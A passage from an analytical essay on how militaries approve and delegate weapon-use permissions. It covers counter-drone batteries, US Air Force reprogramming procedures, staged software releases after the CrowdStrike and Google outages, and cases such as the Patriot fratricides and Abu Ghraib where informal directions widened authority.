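| Deadline after which a request moves up | The wait for an office that does not answer | Nothing, unless silence counts as approval | Incomplete requests; refusals just before the deadline |

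A pre-delegation order should state the trigger, when the crew must switch back, whom the commander must inform, and when the arrangement lapses. For proposal C, headquarters might allow the counter-drone battery to fire automatically when two separate sensors each count more than ten drones within ten minutes, and require the crew to switch back fifteen minutes after the last drone leaves. Requiring a second sensor keeps the commander who gains the authority from also deciding whether the trigger has occurred. If the log contains a dozen raids of eleven or twelve drones and hardly any of nine or ten, someone may be inflating the counts to meet the trigger.

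One real policy is much looser. According to *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), a memorandum of 8 December 2025 gave commanders in the United States discretion to defend military airspace against "all manner of UAS threats", meaning threats from uncrewed aircraft. They may also act beyond the fence line of a base. A commander may act when a threat is present, and the commander alone judges whether one is.

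An approved range saves the most time when it covers several settings, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four settings with five values each give 625 combinations, and no force will test them all. The approval should therefore list the combinations the reviewers examined. It might allow fire at 5 km if an operator approves each shot, and automatic fire at 3 km but not at 5 km.

Interim approval relies on incomplete evidence. If a gun fires no wrong shot in *n* independent tests, its true rate of wrong shots could still be about 3/*n*, because a gun with that rate would pass all the tests one time in twenty. A hundred clean tests therefore rule out only rates above roughly 3%, and ruling out rates above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean tests. An expiry date alone gives little protection, because a battery could fire hundreds of shots in one night. The approver should therefore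 limit the number of shots as well as the number of days. After a hundred clean tests, a cap of ten shots would keep the expected number of wrong shots to about 0.3 at most.

A unit that reuses another unit's test results should record every difference between the two installations, including software versions, settings, surroundings and expected targets. Results are misused if, for example, one base cites a second base's clearance, the second cites a third's, and only the third ran any tests, with an older classifier.

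A deadline does not remove a check if requests not decided in time go to a more senior official for a decision. It can still distort behaviour. A requester may submit little supporting evidence and wait for the deadline to pass, while an office that needs more time may refuse on the last day because a refusal meets the deadline.

### How the US Air Force reprograms electronic-warfare equipment

Electronic warfare has the most developed procedure for urgent changes of any military field. Military aircraft carry receivers that warn of enemy radars and jammers that disrupt those radars. Both depend on stored mission data, as the F-35 does, and somebody has to update that data when an enemy changes a radar's signal.

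The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) sets out the procedure, whose code name is Pacer Ware. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Analysts compare newly collected signals with the stored ones, partly with software that flags changes. Aircrew can also start the process by reporting that their equipment responded badly.
2. A reprogramming centre, which writes and tests the data, asks intelligence analysts whether the enemy system has really changed. It begins work without waiting for their answer. If the process began with a request from aircrew, a major command (one of the Air Force's large headquarters) or the electronic-warfare cell of the air commander in the theatre validates it.
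3. Engineers determine what the new signal does to each type of equipment. Together with the commands affected, they choose between doing nothing, changing tactics, rewriting data or software, and changing the hardware. They tell units about the problem at once and recommend interim tactics.
4. The centre writes the change, tests it in the laboratory and, if necessary, in flight. It then sends units a message that explains what will happen if they install the change and what will happen if they do not.
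5. The operations directorate of the major command, or the electronic-warfare cell, authorises installation in an "implementation message".
6. The unit's commander decides which software to load, and maintenance crews load it. The unit reports within 72 hours of finishing and describes any problems.

Whoever submits a request proposes one of three priorities, which the command and the reprogramming centre then assess.

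| Priority | Typical reason | Target time | Who authorises release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | In combat, equipment cannot respond adequately to a threat, or a fault could kill someone | The centre releases the change within 24 hours of validation; units load it immediately | Major command or electronic-warfare cell |
| Urgent | In a crisis, a deficiency seriously threatens the mission | The change reaches units within 72 hours of validation, unless the command and the centre negotiate another time | The same |
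| Routine | The equipment mostly copes but has minor errors | The next scheduled update; the authorising office sets a final date for loading | The same |

Under the procedure, the same offices release changes at every priority, so in an emergency they work faster but do not pass the decision to someone more junior. However, a major command may issue a standing implementation message, which lets units load new data as soon as the centre's instructions arrive. This is pre-delegation, since the command no longer decides on each change separately.

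Much of the time saved comes from working in parallel. The centre writes new data while analysts are still checking whether the threat is real, and if they conclude that it is not, the force has lost only some engineers' work. The early message about tactics also gives crews something to do before the software arrives, and the Patriot crew at Dhahran needed such a message.

In an emergency, the Air Force postpones one test. Before releasing routine and urgent changes, the centre checks that new mission data works with the equipment that maintenance crews use to load and test aircraft systems. Emergency data goes out before this check. A failure would mostly confuse mechanics, and if the test equipment reports a fault that does not exist, the centre can tell the crews to ignore it. Emergency data must still go through the laboratory test, which shows how the jammer will behave. New versions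 of the underlying program always have to pass the equipment check, even in an emergency.

Headquarters permits units to load a change without ordering them to. The manual describes the implementation message as "authorization, not direction", although units are also supposed to act immediately on emergency messages. Luke Air Force Base's *Serene Byte/Pacer Ware Procedures* (2024), the local rules of a fighter wing in Arizona, explicitly require a second, local decision. After headquarters authorises a change, an officer briefs the commander of the operations group on its effect, and nobody may reprogram an aircraft until that commander approves. The wing immediately reports the first aircraft successfully reprogrammed and lists every aircraft by tail number. These reports confirm to headquarters that the change was loaded, a confirmation that the American process for rules of engagement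 lacks.

Units also practise urgent changes in exercises called Serene Byte, in which they receive messages and load new settings as they would in a crisis. At Luke, they normally have to restore the equipment's original configuration afterwards, so they practise reversing a change as well as loading it.

The target times are less demanding than they look, because they are measured from validation, and detecting and validating a new signal may take much longer than 24 hours. They are also goals, and the Air Force does not appear to publish how often it meets them. Breaking Defense reports that the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which does much of this work, has been trying to deliver some updates in about three hours. Updates that fast would be much harder for equipment with decades-old electronics and custom software. In 2023 the wing was also evaluating a faster process called Agile Integrated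 Reprogramming, according to Aronson (2023), one of its officers.

A counter-drone force could copy the messages, the two approvals and the exercises, but should be careful about copying the release times. A jammer with wrong data may fail to protect its aircraft, whereas a wrong label in a classifier may cause a weapon on automatic fire to shoot at a helicopter. The force can promise a 24-hour release only for changes that it can test properly in that time.

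The Air Force also does not treat a change to mission data alone as a modification of the aircraft, so the unit does not need to submit a modification proposal. That makes sense for a list of radar signals. But a retrained classifier is also a file of numbers loaded into existing hardware, so an office in a hurry might classify it as data too, even though it can change what the gun selects.

### The counter-drone memorandum

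Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 applies several of the same methods to weapons approval. It provides for 10-day legal reviews and for notice to the secretary's office after 30 days without an answer. Every approval step must have a person responsible for it, a deadline and a way to refer it to a higher official, according to ExecutiveGov. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, the approving office is to issue an interim, conditional or time-limited approval while the remaining paperwork is completed. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, avoids extensive legal review.

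The memorandum also requires approving offices to treat delay as an operational risk, and commanders to weigh it alongside the risk of using the weapon. An office that refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will also keep hazard assessments and approved safety measures for other units to use.

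Under the corrected copy of 5 November, officials must also tell the task force about each delay or denial they record as a "risk of inaction". The corrections are small. Vincent found that they remove a deputy general counsel from the process and send completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead.

None of this changes the rules on operational use. The Pentagon's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, specifically excludes activities under section 130i of title 10 of the US Code, which allows the armed forces to act against drones that threaten certain sites in the United States. It also says the memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

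The 30-day limit suits purchases and technical clearances better than changes during a raid. In the earlier example, drones that got past an outdated rule destroyed 0.02 helicopters an hour. Thirty days is 720 hours, so at that rate the base would lose about 14 helicopters before the secretary's office heard about the request. Operational changes need a deadline measured in hours, like the one for the Air Force's emergency priority.

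The duty to explain refusals but not approvals gives an approving officer a reason to accept more risk. Suppose he rates the harm of refusing a request at 2 and the damage from an accident at 100. He should approve the request if the chance of an accident is below 2%. If he rates the work of explaining and defending a refusal at 1, he will approve anything below 3%. Requiring equal work for an approval would bring the threshold back to 2%, because it would add 1 to the burden of approving as well.

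Hegseth has a reasonable answer to this. An officer may lose his career over an accident he approved, but hardly anyone traces a successful drone attack back to a request he refused. If he counted the harm of refusing as only 1, he was rejecting everything above a 1% risk, and the extra work of refusing moves him to the right threshold. Which description is correct depends on how cautious the offices were before September, and the Pentagon has not published the numbers of requests, refusals and accidents needed to determine that.

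Published accounts of the memorandum mention no matching duty to sign reasons for an approval. Other rules produce part of such a record, because the services must share completed legal reviews and an interim approval needs some test result to support it. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 also requires organisations to verify that an AI-enabled system's performance meets suitable benchmarks before deployment, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. But these documents are about the equipment, and none of them has to state why an official accepted the remaining risk at a particular base.

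The task force will therefore receive a file of refusals but no equivalent file of approvals. It can check whether a drone got through after a refusal, but it will have more trouble finding approvals that nearly led to an accident. Its mission also includes speeding up counter-drone work, and its spokesman told Vincent that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy". A better form would have officials briefly record the tests they relied on, the main risk of the decision, and a review date, whether they approve or refuse a request. An inspector outside the task force should then read a random sample of approvals and refusals.

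### The closure of El Paso's airspace

A quick approval can harm people outside the chain of command. Late on 10 February 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, but reopened it within hours. *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had let US Customs and Border Protection use a counter-drone laser near the city. The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser on 20 February, but its users went ahead without the FAA's approval, sources told the German broadcaster DW.

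The administration first attributed the shutdown to Mexican cartel drones entering American airspace. Border officers had apparently fired at something they took for a cartel drone, but one source in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) said it was a balloon.

Hegseth himself had approved lending the laser in January, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Defending the Homeland*, so this was not a case of a local commander exceeding his authority. Even with approval at that level, the decision was made without the FAA's knowledge of nearby flights. A senior approver knows more about his own organisation than a junior one does, but that does not help if the risk falls on another organisation. The request should have included a line for whoever controls the surrounding airspace.

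The FAA could not turn off the laser, but it controlled permission to fly, so it stopped the flights. It closed Texas airspace a second time within a month. The two agencies then agreed to test the laser together at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March. The military said the tests would "specifically address FAA safety concerns", according to Fortune (2026). On 10 April the FAA announced that the laser, with proper controls, did not increase the risk to passengers. The agencies also signed an agreement on precautions, according to Audacy (2026).

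The FAA's finding does not prove that the closures were unnecessary, although people who favour faster approval could cite it as proof. The finding, published in a release that EIN Presswire reposted as *FAA and DOW Sign Landmark Safety Agreement to Protect Southern Border* (2026), concerned a system with safety controls that the agency had examined. It does not show that the February shot was safe. An airspace agreement also would not prevent somebody from mistaking a balloon for a drone.

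On 9 November the Departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced a broader agreement. The FAA will quickly assess the risks of proposed counter-drone systems and recommend ways to reduce those risks (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). If it wants more protection, it can restrict the airspace. The departments have not published the text, and their press release does not describe any FAA power to block the use of a weapon, so the agency's last resort may still be to close the airspace.

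The coordination need not take long. According to UA.News' *US accelerates deployment of counter-drone systems*, an FAA official told Reuters that the agency had approved more than 1,000 requests to coordinate counter-drone measures. The official also said that approval for some systems that police forces are considering may take 24 hours. Since Hegseth reportedly approved the loan in January and the border officers fired in February, even a review of several days would have caused little delay.

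### Two updates that reached everything at once

CrowdStrike, an American company, sells software that watches computers for signs of an attack. It sends this software frequent content updates, small files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a content update to Windows computers worldwide. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

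CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis of August 2024 traced the fault to a mismatch between the content, whose format had 21 fields, and the program on customers' computers, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier updates had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program had never needed to look for a value there. The new update required a specific value, which made the program read past the end of its list. Because the program ran inside the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

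CrowdStrike's automatic validator approved the file because it assumed that the program would supply all 21 values. The company released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But content updates went to all customers at once, because they wanted immediate protection against new attacks. CrowdStrike later corrected the validator and made the program check the length of its list of values. It also began releasing content in stages and gave customers control over when they receive it.

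Google made a similar mistake with a policy. Its Service Control program checks whether each request to Google's cloud services has permission and is within its quota. On 29 May 2025, engineers added code for a new kind of quota check and introduced it region by region. No policy used the new check yet, so the code didn't run and nothing failed. On 12 June, somebody entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region when it read the blank fields.

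According to Google's incident report, the new code could not handle a missing value, and it had no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few users at a time. Google promised to put such flags on all changes to critical programs and to copy data around the world gradually, with time to detect errors. It also planned to make Service Control "fail open", so that customers' requests would go through if a check broke.

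If the mechanism that enforces the battery's firing zone breaks, the gun should not fail open and fire as though it had no zone. But a gun that shuts down completely leaves the base exposed during a raid, so the designers might have it fall back to a manual mode in which an operator confirms both the target and its position.

In both cases the company had introduced its code carefully and then let a small data file activate part of it that had never run in real use. A change to operating permissions can do the same. The software for automatic fire may sit unused in every battery for years until headquarters sends a one-line message allowing it. A force therefore has to release permission changes as carefully as software, even when no code has changed.

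### Staged release, rollback and stop conditions

In a staged release, one or a few units receive a change first, and the others receive it only if those units work properly. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines and waited for them to report, the crash would have hit about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

Software companies usually release updates first to machines that matter little. The Air Force roughly reverses this order with mission data, loading it onto combat aircraft before training and test aircraft because combat aircraft need it most. If there are 20 batteries and a new drone is attacking the base that one of them defends, that battery is probably the right place to start, provided that the change has passed its laboratory tests. It will encounter the new drone soonest and its base loses the most by waiting, while the other 19 batteries lose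 little.

The first stage has to last long enough for a fault to appear. CrowdStrike's fault appeared within minutes. The Patriot's clock error took about 20 hours to grow large enough for a missile to fall outside the search area, so a one-day trial with a restart every eight hours would have missed it. For a classifier, the number of cases matters more than the time. Suppose a new version mistakes one harmless object in 500 for a drone, and 2,000 such objects cross a battery's zone each week. The chance of seeing at least one mistake is 44% after a day, when about 286 objects have crossed, and 98% after a week.

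A force that cannot wait a week can run the new classifier beside the old one on all 20 batteries at once, with only the old one connected to the gun. Together the batteries would see about 240 harmless objects an hour. They would need to see about 1,500 for a 95% chance of at least one mistake, which would take a little over six hours. This does not test how the crew reacts or what happens when the gun fires, so a short first stage is still necessary.

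Rollback means returning to the previous version. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often could not stay on long enough to download the replacement. Technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, which took days. Google had built an off switch for the new code and applied it everywhere within about 40 minutes. Its largest region, in Iowa, still needed up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they relied on.

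Each battery should keep the old classifier in local storage and be able to restore it even if the new one has crashed and the link to headquarters is down. Crews should practise this, as Luke's crews do when they restore their aircraft after an exercise. The permissions must also revert to their earlier settings. If headquarters allowed automatic fire because the new classifier made fewer mistakes, restoring the old classifier while leaving automatic fire on would create a combination that nobody approved.

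A stop condition is a result, chosen before a release begins, that will end the release. Without one, people who worked hard on a change will tend to explain away the first bad results. Suppose the old classifier mislabels about two harmless objects a week. During the new classifier's first week, an operator approves every shot, so a wrong label need not lead to a wrong shot, and the force stops the release at the sixth mistake. A classifier as good as the old one would reach six mistakes by chance in only about one week in 60, while one that made five times as many mistakes would reach six in 93% of weeks. A lower limit would catch more bad versions but also stop more good ones. If the classifier mislabels an aircraft with people on board, the release should stop at the first mistake.

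The crew at the first base should be able to stop the change without asking anyone. Headquarters should then have to approve a restart, because the crew may be under pressure to turn the new version back on.

Changes that tighten permissions also need some care, because an update meant to protect people can cause failures at many sites at once, as CrowdStrike's did. If the new classifier turns out to mistake air ambulances for drones, headquarters can withdraw permission for automatic fire from all 20 batteries at once, because operators can still approve shots. But an order that disabled the guns would leave every base undefended.

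## How informal directions widen authority

Staged releases and stop conditions only control declared changes. An informal direction, such as the base commander's remark that nothing is to get through again, may lead a crew to do more than the written permissions allow without any document on the base changing.

A formal order that loosens the rules, such as Israel's of 7 October 2023, has an author and a text that others can examine and reverse, but an informal direction may have neither. A spoken order may go beyond the written one, subordinates may treat a commander's known wishes as permission, or an exception may become routine. Staff may also relabel an action so that a looser rule covers it, and a technical order may change what a system does in ways that the person who gave it does not see.

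### A spoken order that goes beyond the written one

Commanders often give orders by voice because they have no time to write. If people later disagree about what a commander said, they may have only their memories to rely on.

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs. The first strike killed nine of the 11 people on board, and a second killed the two survivors as they clung to the wreckage. On 28 November, The Washington Post (2025), citing two people with direct knowledge of the operation, reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth had given a spoken directive. One of the two said, "The order was to kill everybody." According to ABC News' *Hegseth responds to report that boat survivors were killed* (2025), the newspaper also claimed that Admiral Frank Bradley ordered the second strike partly to comply with that directive.

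The government denies this. The White House spokeswoman, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that she would reject the claim that Hegseth had ever said it, according to CBS News. She also said that Bradley ordered the second strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Backs Hegseth and Confirms Second Boat Strike* (2025). Hegseth said he watched the first strike live, left for another meeting and learned of the second a couple of hours later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports. He said that Bradley had "complete authority" to order it. On 4 December, Bradley told lawmakers in a classified briefing that nobody had ordered him to kill everyone on board, according to key members of both parties cited in Bloomberg Government's *Admiral Denies ‘Kill All’ Order in Boat Strike, Lawmakers Say* (2025). The Post told Fox News that it stood by its reporting.

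Bradley's denial is important evidence because he would have received the order. He also had reason to deny it, since obeying such an order could expose him to prosecution. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge how well placed they were to know. Hegseth may have said something forceful before the first missile that the two sources took as an order but Bradley did not. The government does not appear to have published the written order for the strike, so it is impossible to tell how much any spoken words added to it.

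The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026) reports that the White House called the second strike self-defence, meant to ensure the boat's destruction, while some legal scholars said that killing the survivors would have been illegal with or without an armed conflict. Turse's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025) reports that Bradley consulted the top lawyer of the Joint Special Operations Command before ordering the strike. A lawyer can advise on whether an attack is legal, but only the secretary can say what he has authorised.

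Later inquiries have not settled what Hegseth said. The Pentagon's inspector general is checking whether forces followed the standard steps for choosing targets, but not whether the strikes were legal. US Southern Command paused the campaign in late June 2026 and resumed it in August with new guidance on identifying boats, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*. In November, House Republicans blocked an attempt to impeach Hegseth by 211 votes to 204. Roza (2026) reports in *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment* that the strikes had killed at least 240 people by then and that Hegseth was still calling them lawful.

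### A commander's known wishes

Sometimes subordinates receive no order. They know what their superiors want, or have approved elsewhere, and conclude that their superiors would approve a new action too.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) documented a case in which informal directions widened authority. On 2 December 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld authorised aggressive interrogation techniques for the prison at Guantánamo Bay, but he withdrew the harsher ones six weeks later. In late 2003, American soldiers at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq stripped detainees, forced them into stress positions and frightened them with dogs. The committee found that these techniques appeared in Iraq only after officials had approved them for Afghanistan and Guantánamo. It concluded that the abuse "was not simply the result of a few soldiers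 acting on their own", as Courthouse News quotes it. The committee said Rumsfeld's authorisation and the policies that followed had "conveyed the message" that physical pressure and degradation were appropriate.

Rumsfeld's approval of harsher interrogation techniques spread further than the limits attached to it. One special operations unit bound for Iraq copied the interrogation procedure of its counterpart in Afghanistan and changed the letterhead. Rumsfeld's withdrawal of the techniques did not spread in the same way, perhaps because nobody had a reason to copy it.

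Senior officials in the Bush administration had described the worst cases as isolated misconduct. The committee's report, which members of both parties endorsed, challenged that claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate report says Rumsfeld to blame for detainee abuse*. Senator Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, told the Senate that senior officials bore significant responsibility for creating the "legal and operational framework for the abuses" (Congressional Record (2009)). The evidence is strong on how the techniques spread but weaker on what each guard believed, since the order of events cannot show why a particular soldier acted. Commanders in Iraq also signed their own interrogation policies, so part of the widening of authority there was formal.

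The same could happen with the counter-drone batteries. If headquarters allows one base to use automatic fire during raids, staff at another base may hear of it and assume that headquarters no longer objects. An approval should therefore name the units it covers and state that no other unit may rely on it. Headquarters should send any withdrawal to everyone who might have seen the approval, including units the approval did not cover.

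### Exceptions that become routine

After the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters there and killed all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi helicopters. A single AWACS radar aircraft was responsible for controlling both the fighters and the helicopters.

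The written rules required fighters to sweep the zone before any other aircraft went in, but the Army's helicopters routinely went in first. They also used the wrong identification code for the zone and stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the day's flight order gave no details about the helicopters and the AWACS controller passed none on, so the F-15 pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were in the area.

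In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, then an Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributed the accident to "practical drift", the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners write rules for days when units depend closely on one another. On most days the units work mostly apart, and following the rules looks like wasted effort. Each unit therefore adapts its habits to its own work, and nothing goes wrong. Newcomers learn the habits instead of the rules. When the units do have to work closely together, each expects the others to be following the written procedure.

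A good safety record does little to expose the drift. Suppose a shortcut causes an accident once in 1,000 flights, and a unit makes 150 flights a year. The unit has an 86% chance of getting through the year without an accident, which would make the shortcut look safe. People who use AI agents can drift in a similar way when they stop reading the requests they approve.

The fighter pilots' permission to fire had not changed, but the rule about sweeping the zone first gave them a reason to think that any helicopter they met at the start of the day was not friendly. That assumption became unsafe once the Army's helicopters were going in early. An exception for one unit had made another unit's unchanged permission more dangerous, so anyone who grants an exception needs to find out who else relies on the rule.

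Snook's explanation spreads the cause over several organisations, and some people think it lets the pilots off too lightly. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review for Congress of the Air Force investigation, noted that the investigators had not discussed the pilots' duty to report an unknown aircraft to the commander aboard the AWACS. Reporting the aircraft might have stopped the attack. Both explanations can be true, because drift can make an individual's mistake fatal without excusing it. The Air Force court-martialled one AWACS officer, and the court acquitted him.

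### Relabelling an action to fit a looser rule

If one rule requires several approvals and another requires hardly any, people in a hurry have a reason to describe what they are doing as something the second rule covers.

Talon Anvil was a secret American cell that directed air strikes on the Islamic State group in Syria. The New York Times reported in December 2021 that the cell had begun to claim self-defence for nearly every strike, even when its targets were miles from any fighting. This let it attack quickly with little oversight. Dave Philipps, one of the reporters, said in an interview aired by the radio station WVAS that a small group had worked out how to sidestep all the safeguards. Some of the loosening was formal. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), in 2016 commanders on the ground gained more authority to approve strikes, and strikes in defence of troops in combat already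 followed a less stringent procedure.

The self-defence label mainly affected the procedure. It could shorten the approval process, but it could not make an unlawful target lawful. In an armed conflict, forces may attack enemy fighters without showing that they are defending themselves, as Chris De Cock, a retired Belgian colonel and military lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024). The duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive harm apply to defensive attacks too.

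Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force sergeant who directed such strikes, rejects the newspaper's account in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He says that a senior officer approved every strike or delegated the approval to a subordinate commander. Planned strikes could take hours, days or weeks to approve, which is too long for troops under attack. The standing rules allow forces to defend their partners as well as themselves, and they set no limit on how far away an attacker can be, since enemy gun trucks closing in on friendly troops may still be miles off. Several current and former senior officers also denied a widespread pattern of carelessness about civilians.

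Bryant is right that distance alone proves little, because artillery can threaten troops from miles away. But he also gives the example of an enemy commander who has organised earlier attacks and is coordinating more. If striking that commander counts as self-defence, the label covers much of an enemy's leadership at almost any time and no longer separates emergencies from ordinary operations. Bryant also cites a 2018 military review, which found that delegating approval had not directly increased civilian casualties. That finding concerns who approved the strikes and does not show whether the people requesting them described them accurately.

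A strike at Baghuz in Syria on 18 March 2019, which may have killed dozens of civilians, raised the same dispute. According to Task & Purpose's summary of reporting by The New York Times, the unit involved, Task Force 9, may have repeatedly avoided checks on civilian casualties by claiming that friendly forces were in imminent danger. A Department of the Army review found that the ground force commander had acted within defensive rules of engagement, had needed to protect partner forces and had not known that civilians were within the blast radius. The review answers the allegation for that strike only. Testing it for the whole campaign would require comparing each claim of self-defence with the video and the positions of friendly troops at the time, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published such a comparison.

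### A technical order with an unseen effect

In the first weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and then a US Navy F/A-18. After these accidents, John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's work on how operators could better supervise the system. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how an order to prepare for a shot caused one of the two shootdowns.

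The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look at each target before the system could fire. From then on, the automatic mode could shoot only when the launchers were off standby.

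| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No shot | A shot if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | No shot | A shot unless an operator stops it |

In April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who controlled several batteries from the battalion's command post, wanted to prepare for a possible attack and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile searched for its target with its own seeker, but there was no ballistic missile to find, and it destroyed a nearby F/A-18.

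The director thought he was making the move from standby to ready in the table's top row, but the batteries were in the bottom row. The standby rule was meant as a restriction, but it had also turned a routine readiness order into an order to fire. Anyone who uses a technical setting as a safeguard should therefore check every other order that changes the setting.

An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight, since the crews in both accidents did what they had been trained to do. In his preface to *Patriot Wars*, Paul Scharre, who had worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, attributes the two losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

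*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for the cause much earlier, in how the Army and its contractor developed the software. Operators had little say until the late stages, when changes had become expensive. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and the Army fielded it anyway. He too criticises this way of developing systems, but he calls such accidents "normal", meaning that they are bound to happen in a system whose parts can interact in unexpected ways. *Machine Failing* is more hopeful about prevention. A designer who had worked with crews might have put a warning on the director's screen that "ready" would now mean "fire". But commanders introduced the standby rule in the middle of the war, and no designer could have planned for every improvised safeguard.

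After the second accident, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to engage targets on their own, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took them out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission from another headquarters. The unintended widening of the units' authority had led to a severe restriction of it. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

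### When initiative is legitimate

Armed forces also teach subordinates to act without waiting for instructions. Under the doctrine of mission command, a superior explains the purpose of an operation, called the intent, and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. If their orders no longer fit the situation, they should act on the intent. By that standard, a crew that waits for written approval while a raid destroys the base has also failed.

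Ian Kippen, a retired British officer who planned operations for NATO, makes the case for initiative in a 2021 essay also called *Rules of Engagement*. He expects that Russia would jam communications in the first days of a war, forcing commanders to think for themselves. In his view, they would still need to know exactly which actions their governments had authorised, so that they could act boldly without relying on self-defence as a catch-all. The rules must also suit the operation. Kippen once found that staff had copied the rules for an exercise from an earlier one with a completely different scenario.

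There is evidence that some freedom to depart from procedures makes organisations safer. Organisations that researchers call "high reliability", such as the crews of American nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, run dangerous technology with few accidents. *Machine Failing* reports that one way they stay safe is by letting experienced people at the front line bypass certain bureaucratic steps. A force that punished every departure from procedure could lose that benefit.

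A unit may use its initiative to change how it carries out its task within its existing permissions. It changes the permissions themselves when it does something that would have needed approval the day before. Suppose the base loses contact with headquarters, and the commander's known intent is to protect the parked helicopters. The shift leader may move the gun, reorganise the watch or choose which drone to shoot first, because none of these needed approval before the link broke. He may not extend the firing zone from 3 km to 5 km just because headquarters would probably want him to, since that would treat headquarters' likely wishes as a decision.

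The default also matters, because the permissive American standing ROE leave a commander much more room for initiative than rules that list everything he may do. A stated limit, such as 3 km, applies under either default.

The hardest case is when a drone at 4 km is about to kill someone outside the unit and the commander cannot radio anyone with the authority to decide. The right of unit self-defence may not apply, but a commander who fires anyway may have made the right moral choice. He should report the shot at once as a departure from his permissions and let his superiors decide whether to excuse it and whether to change the limit. If the crew keep firing at 4 km in the following days without asking, they have extended the base's firing zone without approval.

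### How informal widening shows in records

Sensors, guns and duty logs record actions even when nobody has recorded a decision. An auditor can look for four signs:

- A growing share of actions relies on one exception. This is how relabelling tends to show, because each strike has a valid authorisation on paper and only the total looks odd. Heavier fighting can produce the same trend.
- Actions have no matching authorisation. Spoken orders and assumptions about a commander's wishes leave such gaps, but so do lost messages.
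- Units under the same rules behave differently. One may have drifted, or it may face more attacks or have a national caveat.
- Officers wrote approvals after the event. They may have been recording a genuine decision made by voice, or covering for an action that nobody had approved.

A real problem can exist without any of these signs. If all units drift together, comparing them won't reveal the drift. A technical order with an unseen effect may leave no pattern before it causes an accident. To catch such an order in time, a force has to check which orders can put the system into a state in which it fires.

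Records are also reliable only if the people who keep them are honest. Australia's Brereton inquiry found evidence of 39 murders by special forces in Afghanistan, and Kippen writes that military legal advisers had been complicit in cover-ups. The gun should therefore log its shots automatically, and the log should go to somebody outside the unit.

### An invented audit of four batteries

Suppose four batteries guard the sides of a large base under the same rules. They may fire within 3 km if an operator approves each shot. Beyond 3 km they may fire only in self-defence or with prior written approval from headquarters. The limit is set by instruction, so the guns can physically shoot further. An auditor takes six months of the guns' automatic logs and looks for the authority behind each shot beyond 3 km.

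| Battery | All engagements | Beyond 3 km | Self-defence claimed | Approved before | Approved after | No authority found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
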